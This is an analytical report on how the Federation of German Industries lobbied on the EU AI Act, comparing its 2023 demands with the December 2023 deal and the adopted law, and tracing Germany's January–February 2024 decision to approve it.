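# The Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the EU AI Act: the December 2023 deal, Germany's approval and the adopted law

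## The BDI and what it wanted from the AI Act before the deal

The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) is the umbrella association of German industry. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In between, the BDI commented on the draft article by article. It supported the law's basic idea that duties should rise with risk, but opposed much of what the European Parliament had added by the summer of 2023.

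Companies cannot join the BDI directly. Its members are 38 associations, each representing a whole industrial or service sector, according to the BDI's *Members* page. In the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the BDI says these associations represent more than 100,000 companies with about eight million employees in Germany. Bitkom, the digital association, has more than 2,300 member companies, according to its *About us* page. The smaller German AI Association represents some 400 start-ups and small firms that develop or apply AI. Most of the companies the BDI represents buy AI rather than make it. They use it in their factories and build it into machines, cars and medical devices, which EU safety law already covers. The BDI came to call a second set of requirements for these products "double regulation".

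### How the Act works and how it became law

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. To sell or use high-risk systems, companies must meet duties that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 52 of the draft sets lighter transparency duties for chatbots and for deepfakes, meaning images, sound or video that AI has made to look authentic. The Act adds no duties for most other AI systems.

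An AI system could be high-risk in two ways. Annex III listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex II (Annex I in the adopted text) listed EU product-safety laws. AI was high-risk under this route if it was a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law required an outside body to certify the product. Machinery and medical devices fell under this rule. The draft applied to cars and aircraft indirectly, through later changes to their own approval rules.

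The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to Radel-Cormann's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (2024). Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a common text in closed meetings known as the trilogue. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) that the final round lasted 37 hours.

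A trilogue deal still needs the governments' approval. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, confirms the text and authorises the Council's Presidency to send Parliament a formal offer. It did this in May 2026 for amendments to the AI Act, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament then votes in plenary, and ministers adopt the law. The German coalition hesitated in early 2024, before Coreper voted on the original Act.

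### The position papers of July and September 2023

The BDI published two papers on what it wanted from the trilogue. The first, *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), listed nine core demands and was published in July 2023 with the BDA, the umbrella organisation of German employers. On 19 September the BDI published a longer paper of its own, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), edited by Polina Khubbeeva.

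In its September paper, the BDI assumed that only points already in one of the three institutions' texts could still reach the final law. For each article, it therefore compared the three versions and named the one it preferred. It left out older objections that no institution had taken up, so the absence of an objection does not mean the BDI agreed. Under fifteen headings, it chose Parliament's version eight times, alone or alongside another, and the Council's version just as often. It rejected all the available options only twice, on the fundamental rights impact assessment and on foundation models, and both of those provisions came from Parliament.

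**Definition.** The BDI wanted a narrow definition of AI that was compatible with the OECD's. It reasoned that companies that sell worldwide need a term that means the same thing everywhere. Its own version was a machine-based system that can learn and that works with "elements of autonomy". This differed slightly from the OECD's definition, which did not require learning. The BDI feared that Parliament's wording would cover any computer program that produces an output, because the limits appeared only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. In July the BDI and BDA had gone further and asked that the law cover only systems that keep learning by themselves. Taken literally, that would have excluded most AI on the market, including chatbots, because developers usually fix a model's parameters before release. The two associations' example suggests a narrower aim, which was to exclude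 industrial robotics that factories have used for years.

The BDI argued that only systems that "truly pose a significant threat" to health, safety or fundamental rights should count as high-risk, and it called a wrong classification "disastrous" given the duties that follow. For regulated products, it wanted AI to be high-risk only if it directly influences the safety-relevant elements that make outside certification necessary. If a machine needs certification because of its blades, for example, software that stops the blades when a hand comes near would be high-risk under this test, but software that predicts when a bearing will wear out would not.

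For the uses listed in Annex III, the BDI preferred the Council's text, which exempted systems whose role was "purely accessory". It also liked Parliament's idea of tying high-risk status to the significance of the harm, provided that guidelines explained how this applied in factories and that industry had a say in them. But it objected to the accompanying procedure, under which, as the BDI described it, a provider who thought a listed system harmless would have to notify the regulator and wait for confirmation. The BDI said this would burden both providers and regulators and slow innovation.

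*Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* complains throughout about overlapping law. The BDI wanted sectoral legislation to set the AI rules for heavily regulated industries, such as medical devices and aviation. It "strongly" objected to Parliament's change to Article 8, on compliance, because it expected conflicts with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product safety. In July the BDI and BDA had also asked that providers certify high-risk systems themselves. They wrote that compulsory outside assessment costs money, takes time and hardly lowers risk, and should stay limited to especially risky applications in particular sectors.

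Parliament wanted deployers, the companies and authorities that use a high-risk system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it. The BDI welcomed the special provision for small firms but called the general duty an unjustified barrier to market entry and asked for it to be deleted or clarified. Its main argument was that the duty was redundant because the provider's risk management would already cover fundamental rights under Parliament's Article 9. This is the weakest argument in the paper, because a page or two earlier the BDI had objected to adding fundamental rights to Article 9, saying that nobody could meaningfully evaluate so broad a requirement. If the BDI had won both points, Parliament's fundamental rights check would have been removed from the duties of both providers and deployers.

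The BDI argued that a strict duty of human oversight could amount to a ban, because some processes run too fast for a person to supervise and in others human intervention would itself be dangerous. It therefore accepted Parliament's wording, which adapted oversight to the context and the level of automation. It wanted to keep the permission to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. It rejected a duty to record energy consumption, which it thought environmental law should handle. It wanted only national authorities, not the Commission, to be able to demand information from companies, but it backed Parliament's plan for harmonised enforcement because it feared that national authorities would otherwise apply the law differently.

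**Labelling and deadlines.** The BDI welcomed transparency about AI-generated content in principle. It wanted the duty to label limited to deepfakes, with the Council's exemptions, because it saw no workable way for users to label text written partly with AI. It also worried that authorities might apply rules meant for chatbots to all AI-assisted decisions, including those in industrial production. It called a transition period of 36 months the "absolute minimum" for both companies and market surveillance authorities. In July, it and the BDA had asked for 36 months instead of the planned 24, and had suggested 48 months for high-risk systems under Annex II.

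Several of the nine July demands covered matters that the BDI did not raise in September. The associations wanted faster work on technical standards and a consistent set of them from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. They welcomed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision, but added that sandboxes could not make up for restrictive rules elsewhere in the Act. They asked the EU to finish the AI Act before negotiating new liability rules, and opposed both a full reversal of the burden of proof and compulsory insurance. On AI at work, they wanted employers to deal with works councils under existing co-determination law, without needing the consent of each employee affected. The remaining demands covered definitions, risk classes, transition periods, implementation and foundation models.

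### Foundation models and the letter with MEDEF

Foundation models, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, serve many purposes, so they fit badly into a law that sorts AI by use. Parliament had therefore proposed Article 28b, which set duties for every provider of such a model, whatever the model's risk. In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, the BDI conceded that the final Act needed some strategy for these systems, but it wanted the duties to fall on whoever determines a system's intended purpose. It argued that the provider of the underlying model often cannot know how others will use it and so cannot reduce risks that depend on the use. It considered assessing effects on democracy and the rule of law to be generally a job for governments. The BDI also asked legislators to drop the public summary of copyrighted training data, which it considered unfeasible, burdensome or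 already regulated. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, and the BDI saw no regulatory gap. In July, the BDI and BDA had asked only for a discussion of the summary's feasibility and a clearer definition of "sufficiently detailed".

Oddly, under the BDI's rule, a machine builder that adapts a language model to diagnose faults would carry the duties in place of the model's developer, because the machine builder sets the purpose. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) thought it "myopic" to place all burdens on the developers of applications, since model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts. The BDI saw part of this problem. It asked for limited information duties so that model providers could not monopolise what others need for compliance, and it wanted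 Parliament's protection of small firms against unfair contract terms extended to larger ones. Such information duties would help a manufacturer find out about a flaw in a model but would not oblige the developer to repair it.

In the autumn the negotiators moved towards a two-tier compromise. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a draft that the Spanish Presidency of the Council presented on 5 November would have required all providers of foundation models to supply technical documentation and show that they comply with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. On 17 November Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the BDI and MEDEF, the French employers' federation, had written to the negotiators to oppose this two-tier regulation of foundation models and general-purpose AI. The objection follows from the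 BDI's September position, since both tiers impose duties before anyone has given the model a purpose. In October Bitkom and the French digital association Numeum had sent a separate letter, which also rejected requirements for foundation models "per se" (Numeum and Bitkom, 2023).

On 18 November, one day after Table.Media's report, the German, French and Italian governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. There would be no sanctions at the start, and a sanction regime would follow only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong, according to a Euractiv report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes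 of conduct*. The governments reasoned that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, which is very nearly the BDI's argument. However, the BDI had not asked for codes of conduct in either of its 2023 papers.

The dates give little support to the idea that the BDI's letter moved the German government. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* shows that France and Germany had already opposed the tiered approach before a technical meeting on 14 November, and Taylor Wessing dates the open break to a Council working group on 9 November. Observers who traced the pressure to particular companies, including Taylor Wessing and Bareis (2023), named developers of foundation models, above all Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, a sharp attack on the governments' paper, Bareis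 objected that self-regulation would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of users, public agencies and smaller firms. The BDI may well have pressed its case in Berlin privately, but the public evidence shows only that it and the government agreed.

Other business groups lobbied for similar aims that month. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 heads of large companies, wrote to the Commission on 24 November. Parts of its letter match the BDI's September paper almost word for word, which suggests shared drafting but doesn't show who wrote the text first.

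The German AI Association (2023) took a more mixed view on 30 November. Its members include developers of foundation models and many firms that build on them. Like the three governments, it wanted the law to focus on applications, and it too criticised a special tier for models with "systemic risk". But it wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for a defined set of model developers, so that companies downstream would get the documentation they need.

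The Commission had meanwhile proposed a compromise on 19 November that kept the two tiers but softened them. Providers would document their models in "model cards", and only models with systemic risk, initially measured by computing power, would face further monitoring duties. The Council of the European Union (2023) noted that negotiators had agreed on a mechanism for classifying systems as high-risk at the fourth political trilogue on 24 October. Foundation models, governance, and the package on prohibited practices and law enforcement were among the questions still open. The fifth trilogue was to follow on 6 December.

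## The December 2023 agreement measured against the BDI's demands

Parliament and Council negotiators reached their deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). The final round had begun on 6 December, and the negotiators were in a hurry. Meyer pointed out in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (2023) that a delay into the new year could have sunk the law in the run-up to the European elections.

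The negotiators had settled the disputed points but had not yet turned them into a legal text. Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023) warns readers to treat its assessment sceptically because there was neither a consolidated text nor a conclusive official statement. The full text became public only on 22 January 2024, after weeks of uncertainty, according to the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024). Until then everyone relied on press releases and a press conference, which were not always a good guide to the law. For example, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists reporting on energy efficiency among the duties for the most powerful models. Article 55 of the adopted Act, which sets those duties, does not mention energy. The Act instead requires most providers of general-purpose models, powerful or not, to include energy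 consumption in their technical documentation.

Web and news searches turned up no BDI statement on the deal, though the BDI may well have made one. The best guide to its view is therefore its September paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, in which it warned against "obligations that could hamper the adoption of AI and innovation in Europe". In the days after the deal, BusinessEurope (2023), the European employers' and industry federation to which the BDI belongs, similarly said that a lack of legal certainty "may hamper AI investments in Europe".

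### Demands and outcomes

Against the text that became law in 2024, before the amendments of 2026, the BDI's main demands fared as follows.

| What the BDI wanted | What the adopted Act provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow definition of AI, compatible with the OECD's and limited to systems that can learn | Article 3: close to the OECD's wording, but learning after release is optional | Partly met |
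| AI in regulated products high-risk only if it directly influences the elements that make outside certification necessary | Article 6(1): no such condition | Refused |
| No high-risk status for systems with a purely accessory role | Article 6(3): exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people | Met |
| No duty to wait for a regulator to confirm an exemption | Article 6(4): the provider documents its own assessment and registers the system | Met |
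| No fundamental rights in the provider's risk management | Article 9: includes them | Refused |
| Permission to process sensitive data to detect bias | Article 10(5): grants it under strict conditions | Met |
| No energy records for high-risk systems | Article 12: contains no such duty | Met |
| Human oversight adapted to context and automation | Article 14: adapts it to risk, autonomy and context | Met |
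| No general duty for deployers to assess fundamental rights | Article 27: a duty for public bodies, providers of public services and some uses in credit and insurance | Partly met |
| Labels for deepfakes only | Article 50: also machine-readable marks for AI-generated content and labels for some texts | Partly met |
| No duties for a general-purpose model before someone sets its purpose | Articles 51 to 55: duties for all providers, and more for models with systemic risk | Refused |
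| No public summary of copyrighted training data | Article 53: a public summary of all training content | Refused |
| Limited information duties towards companies that build on a model | Article 53: documentation for these companies | Met |
| Protection against unfair contract terms for larger firms too | No such protection for any firm; Article 25 allows for voluntary model terms | Refused |
| At least 36 months before the rules apply | Article 113: 36 months for AI in regulated products, 24 for most other rules, 12 for general-purpose models | Partly met |

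The BDI did best on the rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a use on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, spots deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because it profiles people. Meyer reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Amazon, disliked most of the deal but welcomed this exemption. The BDI had also asked for guidelines written with industry's involvement. Article 6 requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples after consulting a board of member states' representatives, but does not mention industry.

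These gains are weak evidence of the BDI's influence. The Council's text had exempted purely accessory systems since December 2022, and the negotiators had agreed on a classification mechanism in October. The Commission's original proposal already permitted the use of sensitive data to counter bias. Since the BDI chose its preferences from the three institutions' existing texts, it was bound to get some of them even if it had no influence.

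For manufacturers, the refusal on Article 6(1) probably outweighs several of the gains. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Software that predicts bearing wear in a machine with dangerous blades could therefore be high-risk if a missed warning might cause a blade to break loose. The BDI's test would not have classed it as high-risk. Article 8 reduces duplicate paperwork by letting manufacturers combine the AI documentation and tests with those they already prepare under laws such as those on machinery or medical devices, but they must still meet both sets of requirements. The BDI had wanted sectoral law to govern medical devices, as it does aircraft, but the Act did not go that far.

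The definition of AI is close to what the BDI wanted. Taylor Wessing (2023) reported from the press conference that it would follow the OECD's definition, and the adopted Article 3 matches that almost word for word. It says that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, which rules out at least some ordinary software. The BDI wanted the article itself to explicitly exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, but that exclusion is in Recital 12. The Act also uses "levels" of autonomy where the BDI wanted "elements".

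In December nobody outside the talks could tell how far the fundamental rights assessment would reach. Parliament's press release called it mandatory and said it also applied to banking and insurance. The adopted Article 27 is much narrower than Parliament's original proposal. A public authority must carry out the assessment, and so must a bank that uses AI to judge a customer's creditworthiness, but a private carmaker that uses AI to select job applicants need not. Most of the companies the BDI represents are therefore not covered, although the article remains in the law. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* (2026) cites the Greens as saying that the 2026 amendments also kept it. The outcome was worse for companies that make high-risk systems, because Article 9 still requires them to manage risks to fundamental rights.

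On labelling, the BDI had objected to putting the whole burden on users and to including text. Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers. Providers must mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also label text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A company's internal reports and most of its marketing therefore need no visible label. The article also does not cover AI-assisted decisions on a production line, which the BDI had feared it would. In February 2026 the BDI nevertheless asked for a 12-month postponement of both the marking and the disclosure duties.

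AI in regulated products got the 36 months the BDI had asked for, until 2 August 2027, though the BDI and BDA had suggested a year more. Most other rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of new general-purpose models had until 2 August 2025, while models already on the market had until 2 August 2027.

### The two tiers for general-purpose models

"General-purpose AI model" is the Act's name for what the 2023 debate called a foundation model. Article 53 sets four main duties for anyone who puts such a model on the market. The provider must:

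- keep technical documentation;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

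Models with "systemic risk" form the second tier. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the tier on other grounds, such as its number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 55, providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

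The BDI and MEDEF had opposed this two-tier structure in their letter, which Table.Media reported in November. The adopted rules are still milder than the proposal the BDI had attacked in September. Fritz-Ulli Pieper, an IT lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Reuters (2023) that generative models were still in scope but that the rules were "more limited and graded than initially". The BDI's main objection to Parliament's Article 28b was that a provider cannot foresee how others will use its model. That objection is now much weaker for models below the second tier, because their providers mainly have to document and disclose. It still applies to the largest models, though their makers are also the best placed to test for dangers that appear across many uses.

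The BDI objected to the training summary, but the adopted duty is broader than the one Parliament proposed. Parliament's version covered only generative models and copyrighted material, whereas the adopted duty covers all general-purpose models and all training content.

Manufacturers gained the most from model providers' duty to inform companies further down the chain. A machine builder that adapts a language model is now legally entitled to basic documentation. But it has no protection if the model's provider dictates an unfair contract, because the final Act drops Parliament's clause on such terms.

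Germany, France and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of rules for these models. The adopted Act gives codes a smaller role, letting providers follow a code of practice to show that they comply until harmonised standards exist. An article published on 5 December by Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, had argued against the three governments' plan, saying that codes alone would amount to lofty principles with no outside check or sanctions. The Act largely addresses that criticism, because the duties are in the law and the Commission can fine providers who breach them. The BDI later criticised the code as well, writing in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a draft "threatens to hinder innovation and investments in AI".

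### How the Act was supposed to hamper innovation

*Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* never sets out the innovation argument from start to finish, but most of its steps are scattered through the paper.

The BDI's argument starts with cost. Documentation, risk management and oversight take money and staff, and beyond some point a company will drop the project. The BDI gave the example of companies that use high-risk systems in industry, where the required oversight sometimes makes a system not worth using. It also expected Parliament's model rules to "escalate costs and complexity for AI developers". Researchers at Stanford CRFM had responded to the concern about models on 1 December with a two-tier proposal that required only disclosures from most providers, at "minimal marginal compliance cost". For smaller firms, defenders of the deal pointed to regulatory sandboxes. Jeannette Gorzala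 of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, said that the provisions for smaller players would "fortify and empower the European AI startup ecosystem", as Meyer reported. But Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI Association, said in the association's statement on the deal, *EU AI Act* (2023), that sandboxes did not settle developers' and investors' worries about getting from the test to the market.

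The cost matters more when a company cannot predict whether it will have to pay. If authorities may classify a harmless system as high-risk, a cautious company will avoid uses near the high-risk boundary as well as those beyond it. The BDI warned of misclassification but did not spell out this effect, which would cause most of the damage to innovation. The exemptions in Article 6(3) address much of the worry for the uses listed in Annex III, but they do not apply to AI in regulated products.

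Third, the BDI asked for clearer roles along the value chain and an even distribution of burdens, and warned of "harmful ambiguities and compliance difficulties" otherwise. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association, likewise called a fair distribution "a prerequisite for widespread industrial adoption". This is a good argument, but it supports the information duties in Article 53 more than it supports light rules for model providers.

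The claim that lawmakers were setting rules before the technology had settled came more from other critics than from the BDI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large American technology companies, told Reuters that the EU should have "hit pause". He argued that technology is usually much easier to fix than bad laws. The BDI's paper, by contrast, accepted a risk-based law that would address even general-purpose models in some way.

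Supporters of the deal pointed to legal certainty, trust and equal rules. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that the Act gave companies "a solid framework" for assessing and reducing risks. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, DIHK (2023), had called in November for a quick agreement and for binding rules that would put companies on an equal footing. Breton called the law a "launchpad" for European start-ups in the race for trustworthy AI, and Steffi Lemke, Germany's consumer protection minister, stressed that companies would have to explain decisions made with AI. The BDI had already accepted much of this. It wrote that transparency "can strengthen societal trust in technology", and it wanted the same enforcement across the EU. It did not dispute that these were good reasons to have a law, but they don't show that this law defined high-risk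 AI correctly or that its duties were worth their cost. In December 2023 neither side had much evidence on those questions.

### What the other associations said

Bitkom (2023) reacted first and most harshly. On 9 December its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the deal a political success for show, at the expense of business and society. He objected mainly that the Act regulates general-purpose models as a technology, whatever their use. He welcomed codes of practice in principle but said they covered only a small part of the requirements, while the rest were rigidly fixed in the law. Four days earlier, Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) had acknowledged that the Act could build trust but warned that fixed rules for models would soon be out of date.

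BusinessEurope was milder. Its director general, Markus J. Beyrer, said on 11 December that Europe needed a rulebook on AI and that the deal was "a positive step". He objected to the rush and the questions it had left open, which he hoped guidelines and secondary legislation would answer. Dominik Rehse, an economist at the research institute ZEW, also welcomed the agreement but found that it left many questions unanswered, including how exactly companies should test AI.

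The German AI Association welcomed the deal as a step towards legal certainty and a common EU framework. It said the outcome was in some respects less strict than Parliament's position. Its reservations were more technical than Bitkom's. It considered the number of training operations a poor measure of risk, since developers were moving towards smaller models that need less hardware. It said the other criteria were too vague and that regulators would have to keep updating them, leaving providers unsure how the rules applied to them. It also regretted that the negotiators had made no Europe-wide commitment to fund AI research.

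On general-purpose models, Bitkom's position comes closest to the BDI's September paper, since both wanted to regulate uses rather than the underlying technology, but this doesn't show that the BDI shared Bitkom's anger. Bitkom feared rules too rigid to keep up with the technology, while the German AI Association feared criteria that would keep changing. Both associations have grounds to object to the Act, which fixes the duties in law but lets the Commission change the threshold. Moving more of the detail into guidelines and codes would have pleased Bitkom but made the German AI Association's problem worse.

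## Germany's decision to approve the Act in January and February 2024

After the December deal, the German government took more than seven weeks to decide whether to vote for it. The government was a coalition of the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). The economics ministry, under Robert Habeck of the Greens, and the justice ministry, under Marco Buschmann of the FDP, shared the lead on the AI Act. The resistance came from Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, who also belonged to the FDP, so the dispute was partly within that party.

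### The report to the Bundestag in December

The government reported to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 13 December 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), neither of the lead ministries had the full text yet. Franziska Brantner, parliamentary state secretary at the economics ministry, gave a positive provisional verdict based on oral accounts and parts of the draft. She said the government had feared worse in the preceding weeks. She was pleased that the law would regulate products and leave research and development alone. She also welcomed the duty to pass information on to smaller companies, which may be liable for a high-risk product and cannot develop it without knowing enough about the model it contains. Germany had pushed for regulatory sandboxes and for codes of practice for models without systemic risk, and she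 counted both as successes.

Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry spoke mainly about facial recognition and other ways of identifying people remotely in public spaces. Germany had wanted to ban real-time identification outright but had found no majority in the Council. The deal instead allowed a few exceptions for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, and Meyer-Cabri thought these limits came close to the German position. The subject mattered to the FDP, which campaigns for civil liberties as well as business. One of its members, Maximilian Mordhorst, asked whether governments that care less about civil rights could find loopholes. He also thought the ban on emotion recognition, which covers workplaces and schools, could have gone further.

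Wissing, who appeared later in the same session, withheld judgment until he could see the text. He supported a European solution but did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. He thought the law should regulate applications rather than the technology, because nobody could foresee how far rules for such a fast-moving technology would reach, and badly fitting ones might drive developers abroad. The BDI had also argued for regulating uses in September, but Wissing did not refer to it. He preferred the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which he had proposed himself. He also complained that anyone who speculated about the result at this stage would be accused of wanting to reject the compromise.

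Reinhard Brandl, of the opposition Christian Democrats, said he liked Wissing's position but saw no sign that it had entered the negotiations. Wissing called this a particularly unsuitable example, since he had represented Germany on AI in the G7 and the government had spoken with one voice at a ministers' meeting the week before. Brandl also doubted that much of the joint paper with France and Italy had survived. Brantner replied that the paper had made a very noticeable difference and that the government had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law altogether. The paper had, however, asked for self-regulation.

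Meyer-Cabri expected the finished text around Christmas, but it became public only on 22 January, eleven days before the ambassadors' vote. Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence* that in mid-January several member states said inconsistencies in the law could cause legal uncertainty, and that Paris and Berlin wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their national champions.

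### Why a German abstention could have sunk the Act

By convention, Germany abstains when its ministries cannot agree on a European law. Wissing could therefore affect the result by withholding his consent, even without winning over his colleagues.

An abstention in the Council has the same effect as a no. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, the Council approves a law of this kind by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Both percentages are based on all member states, so a state that abstains adds nothing to either total. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law by voting no or abstaining, but only if there are at least four of them.

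At the time, Germany had about 19% of the EU's population, France about 15% and Italy about 13%. Their combined 47% was far more than the 35% needed to block the law, but blocking it also required a fourth state, which could have been as small as Malta. If only these three had refused, the other 24 states, with 53% of the population, would have passed the law.

Austria was a possible fourth member of a blocking minority with France, Germany and Italy. Austria and Italy had both expressed concerns about the agreement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The four would have found it hard to agree on a better text, because Austria worried about data protection whereas France and Germany wanted lighter duties for developers, but they only needed to oppose this one to block it.

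Without Germany, the Act was much less likely to be blocked. France, Italy and Austria together had only about 30% of the EU's population, and would have needed the support of a large country such as Poland or several smaller ones. This is why Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law*, wrote that Germany's eventual decision tipped the balance decisively against France.

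Meyer-Cabri had told the committee that Parliament's last plenary session would, as far as he remembered, be in early April, and that if the law was not passed by then, it would have to wait for the next legislative term. A failed vote in February would have left too little time to negotiate another version before the European elections, though it would not necessarily have ended the Act.

Two organisations from the AI sector publicly warned the government against this. On 26 January the German AI Association, or KI Bundesverband (2024), noted the debate in Berlin "with some astonishment" and asked whether a failure might do more collateral damage than the law itself. It expected the elections and the formation of a new Commission to cause months of uncertainty for conventional companies that wanted to introduce AI products, and it doubted that a political signal justified this. The association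 also criticised the text, particularly its definition of AI, and said that if the Act passed, legislators would have to clarify and adapt it quickly. It thought that surveillance of public spaces was a security policy matter for other committees.

A day later appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that promotes the use of AI, called on the government to approve the Act. Its *Stellungnahme zum EU AI Act* (2024) warned that a German abstention could set off a domino effect among other countries, and that having no AI Act would be worse than having this one. The voting rules support the first point, since several governments had doubts and blocking the Act required four of them. The second is harder to assess because it depends on whether a new Parliament and Commission would have produced a better law, and neither organisation tried to show that they would not have. Both focused on the harm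 from delay, which would have affected firms about to sell AI products first.

### Wissing's agreement and the vote in Coreper

Wissing gave way on Tuesday 30 January, saying that the dispute over Germany's position had ended that day with "an acceptable compromise". *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers 2024) reports his statement and cites four sources who had already said that the FDP had dropped its objections. The economics and justice ministries announced the same day that Germany would vote yes.

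Wissing said he had achieved improvements to protect small and medium-sized companies from disproportionate requirements, but gave no details. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quotes his statement that he had campaigned "until the very end" for rules friendlier to innovation. He also promised that Germany would use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation" when it implemented the Act.

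Most observers thought Wissing had lost. Table.Media wrote that he had wanted a different AI Act but had not got his way. Bertuzzi reported that Wissing's coalition partners had left him isolated and that he had to drop his reservations. A source told Agence Europe that the text had hardly changed at the last minute.

The improvements Wissing spoke of are also hard to find in the government's own account. On 2 February the economics ministry, BMWK (2024), published a list of what the negotiations had achieved. It included the exclusion of research, limits on biometric surveillance, codes of practice for general-purpose models and, for smaller companies, sandboxes and better access to information. Brantner and Meyer-Cabri had reported all of these to the Bundestag on 13 December, before the January dispute began. Wissing may have helped to secure some of them during the trilogue, but nothing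 on the list clearly resulted from his holding out afterwards.

He may have won something outside the legal text. The governments attached a declaration to their vote, and a source told Agence Europe that it allowed "some of us to have our wishes met again". Table.Media reported on 5 February that the member states had given the Commission specific tasks. France's gains are clearer. According to Agence Europe, it obtained regular updates of the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and a recital that protects business secrets where the law requires openness about copyright.

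The promise about double regulation was the part of Wissing's statement closest to the BDI's concerns, but a German minister had limited power to keep it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Germany could spare manufacturers a second supervisory authority by having the authorities that already check machines or medical devices also supervise the AI in them. But only a change in EU law could release manufacturers from the Act's requirements or the existing product requirements.

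Coreper approved the Act unanimously on Friday 2 February. Habeck said that the balancing act between AI's potential and its risks had succeeded, and Buschmann called it "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe". BMWK named their two ministries as responsible for Germany's position but did not mention Wissing's. BMWK also promised to work for an implementation that favoured innovation and avoided red tape. Marvi and Zorn (2024), the SPD's two spokesmen on the subject, expressed relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*.

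The governments were probably less content than their unanimous vote suggests. Once Germany had agreed, France had little prospect of blocking the law and more to gain from influencing how the EU applied it. After the vote, France announced that it would like to host the new AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models. Austria voted yes but sent the other governments a statement of its concerns. Ministers formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2024).

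### Bitkom and the BDI

Bitkom, which had harshly attacked the December deal, did not call for Germany to reject the Act in its statements on the German decision. On 30 January its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said the hold-up should now be over and the Act could improve the legal certainty companies urgently needed. Bitkom (2024) said this would depend on how the EU and Germany interpreted the rules, and wanted authorities to weigh the opportunities of AI as well as its risks.

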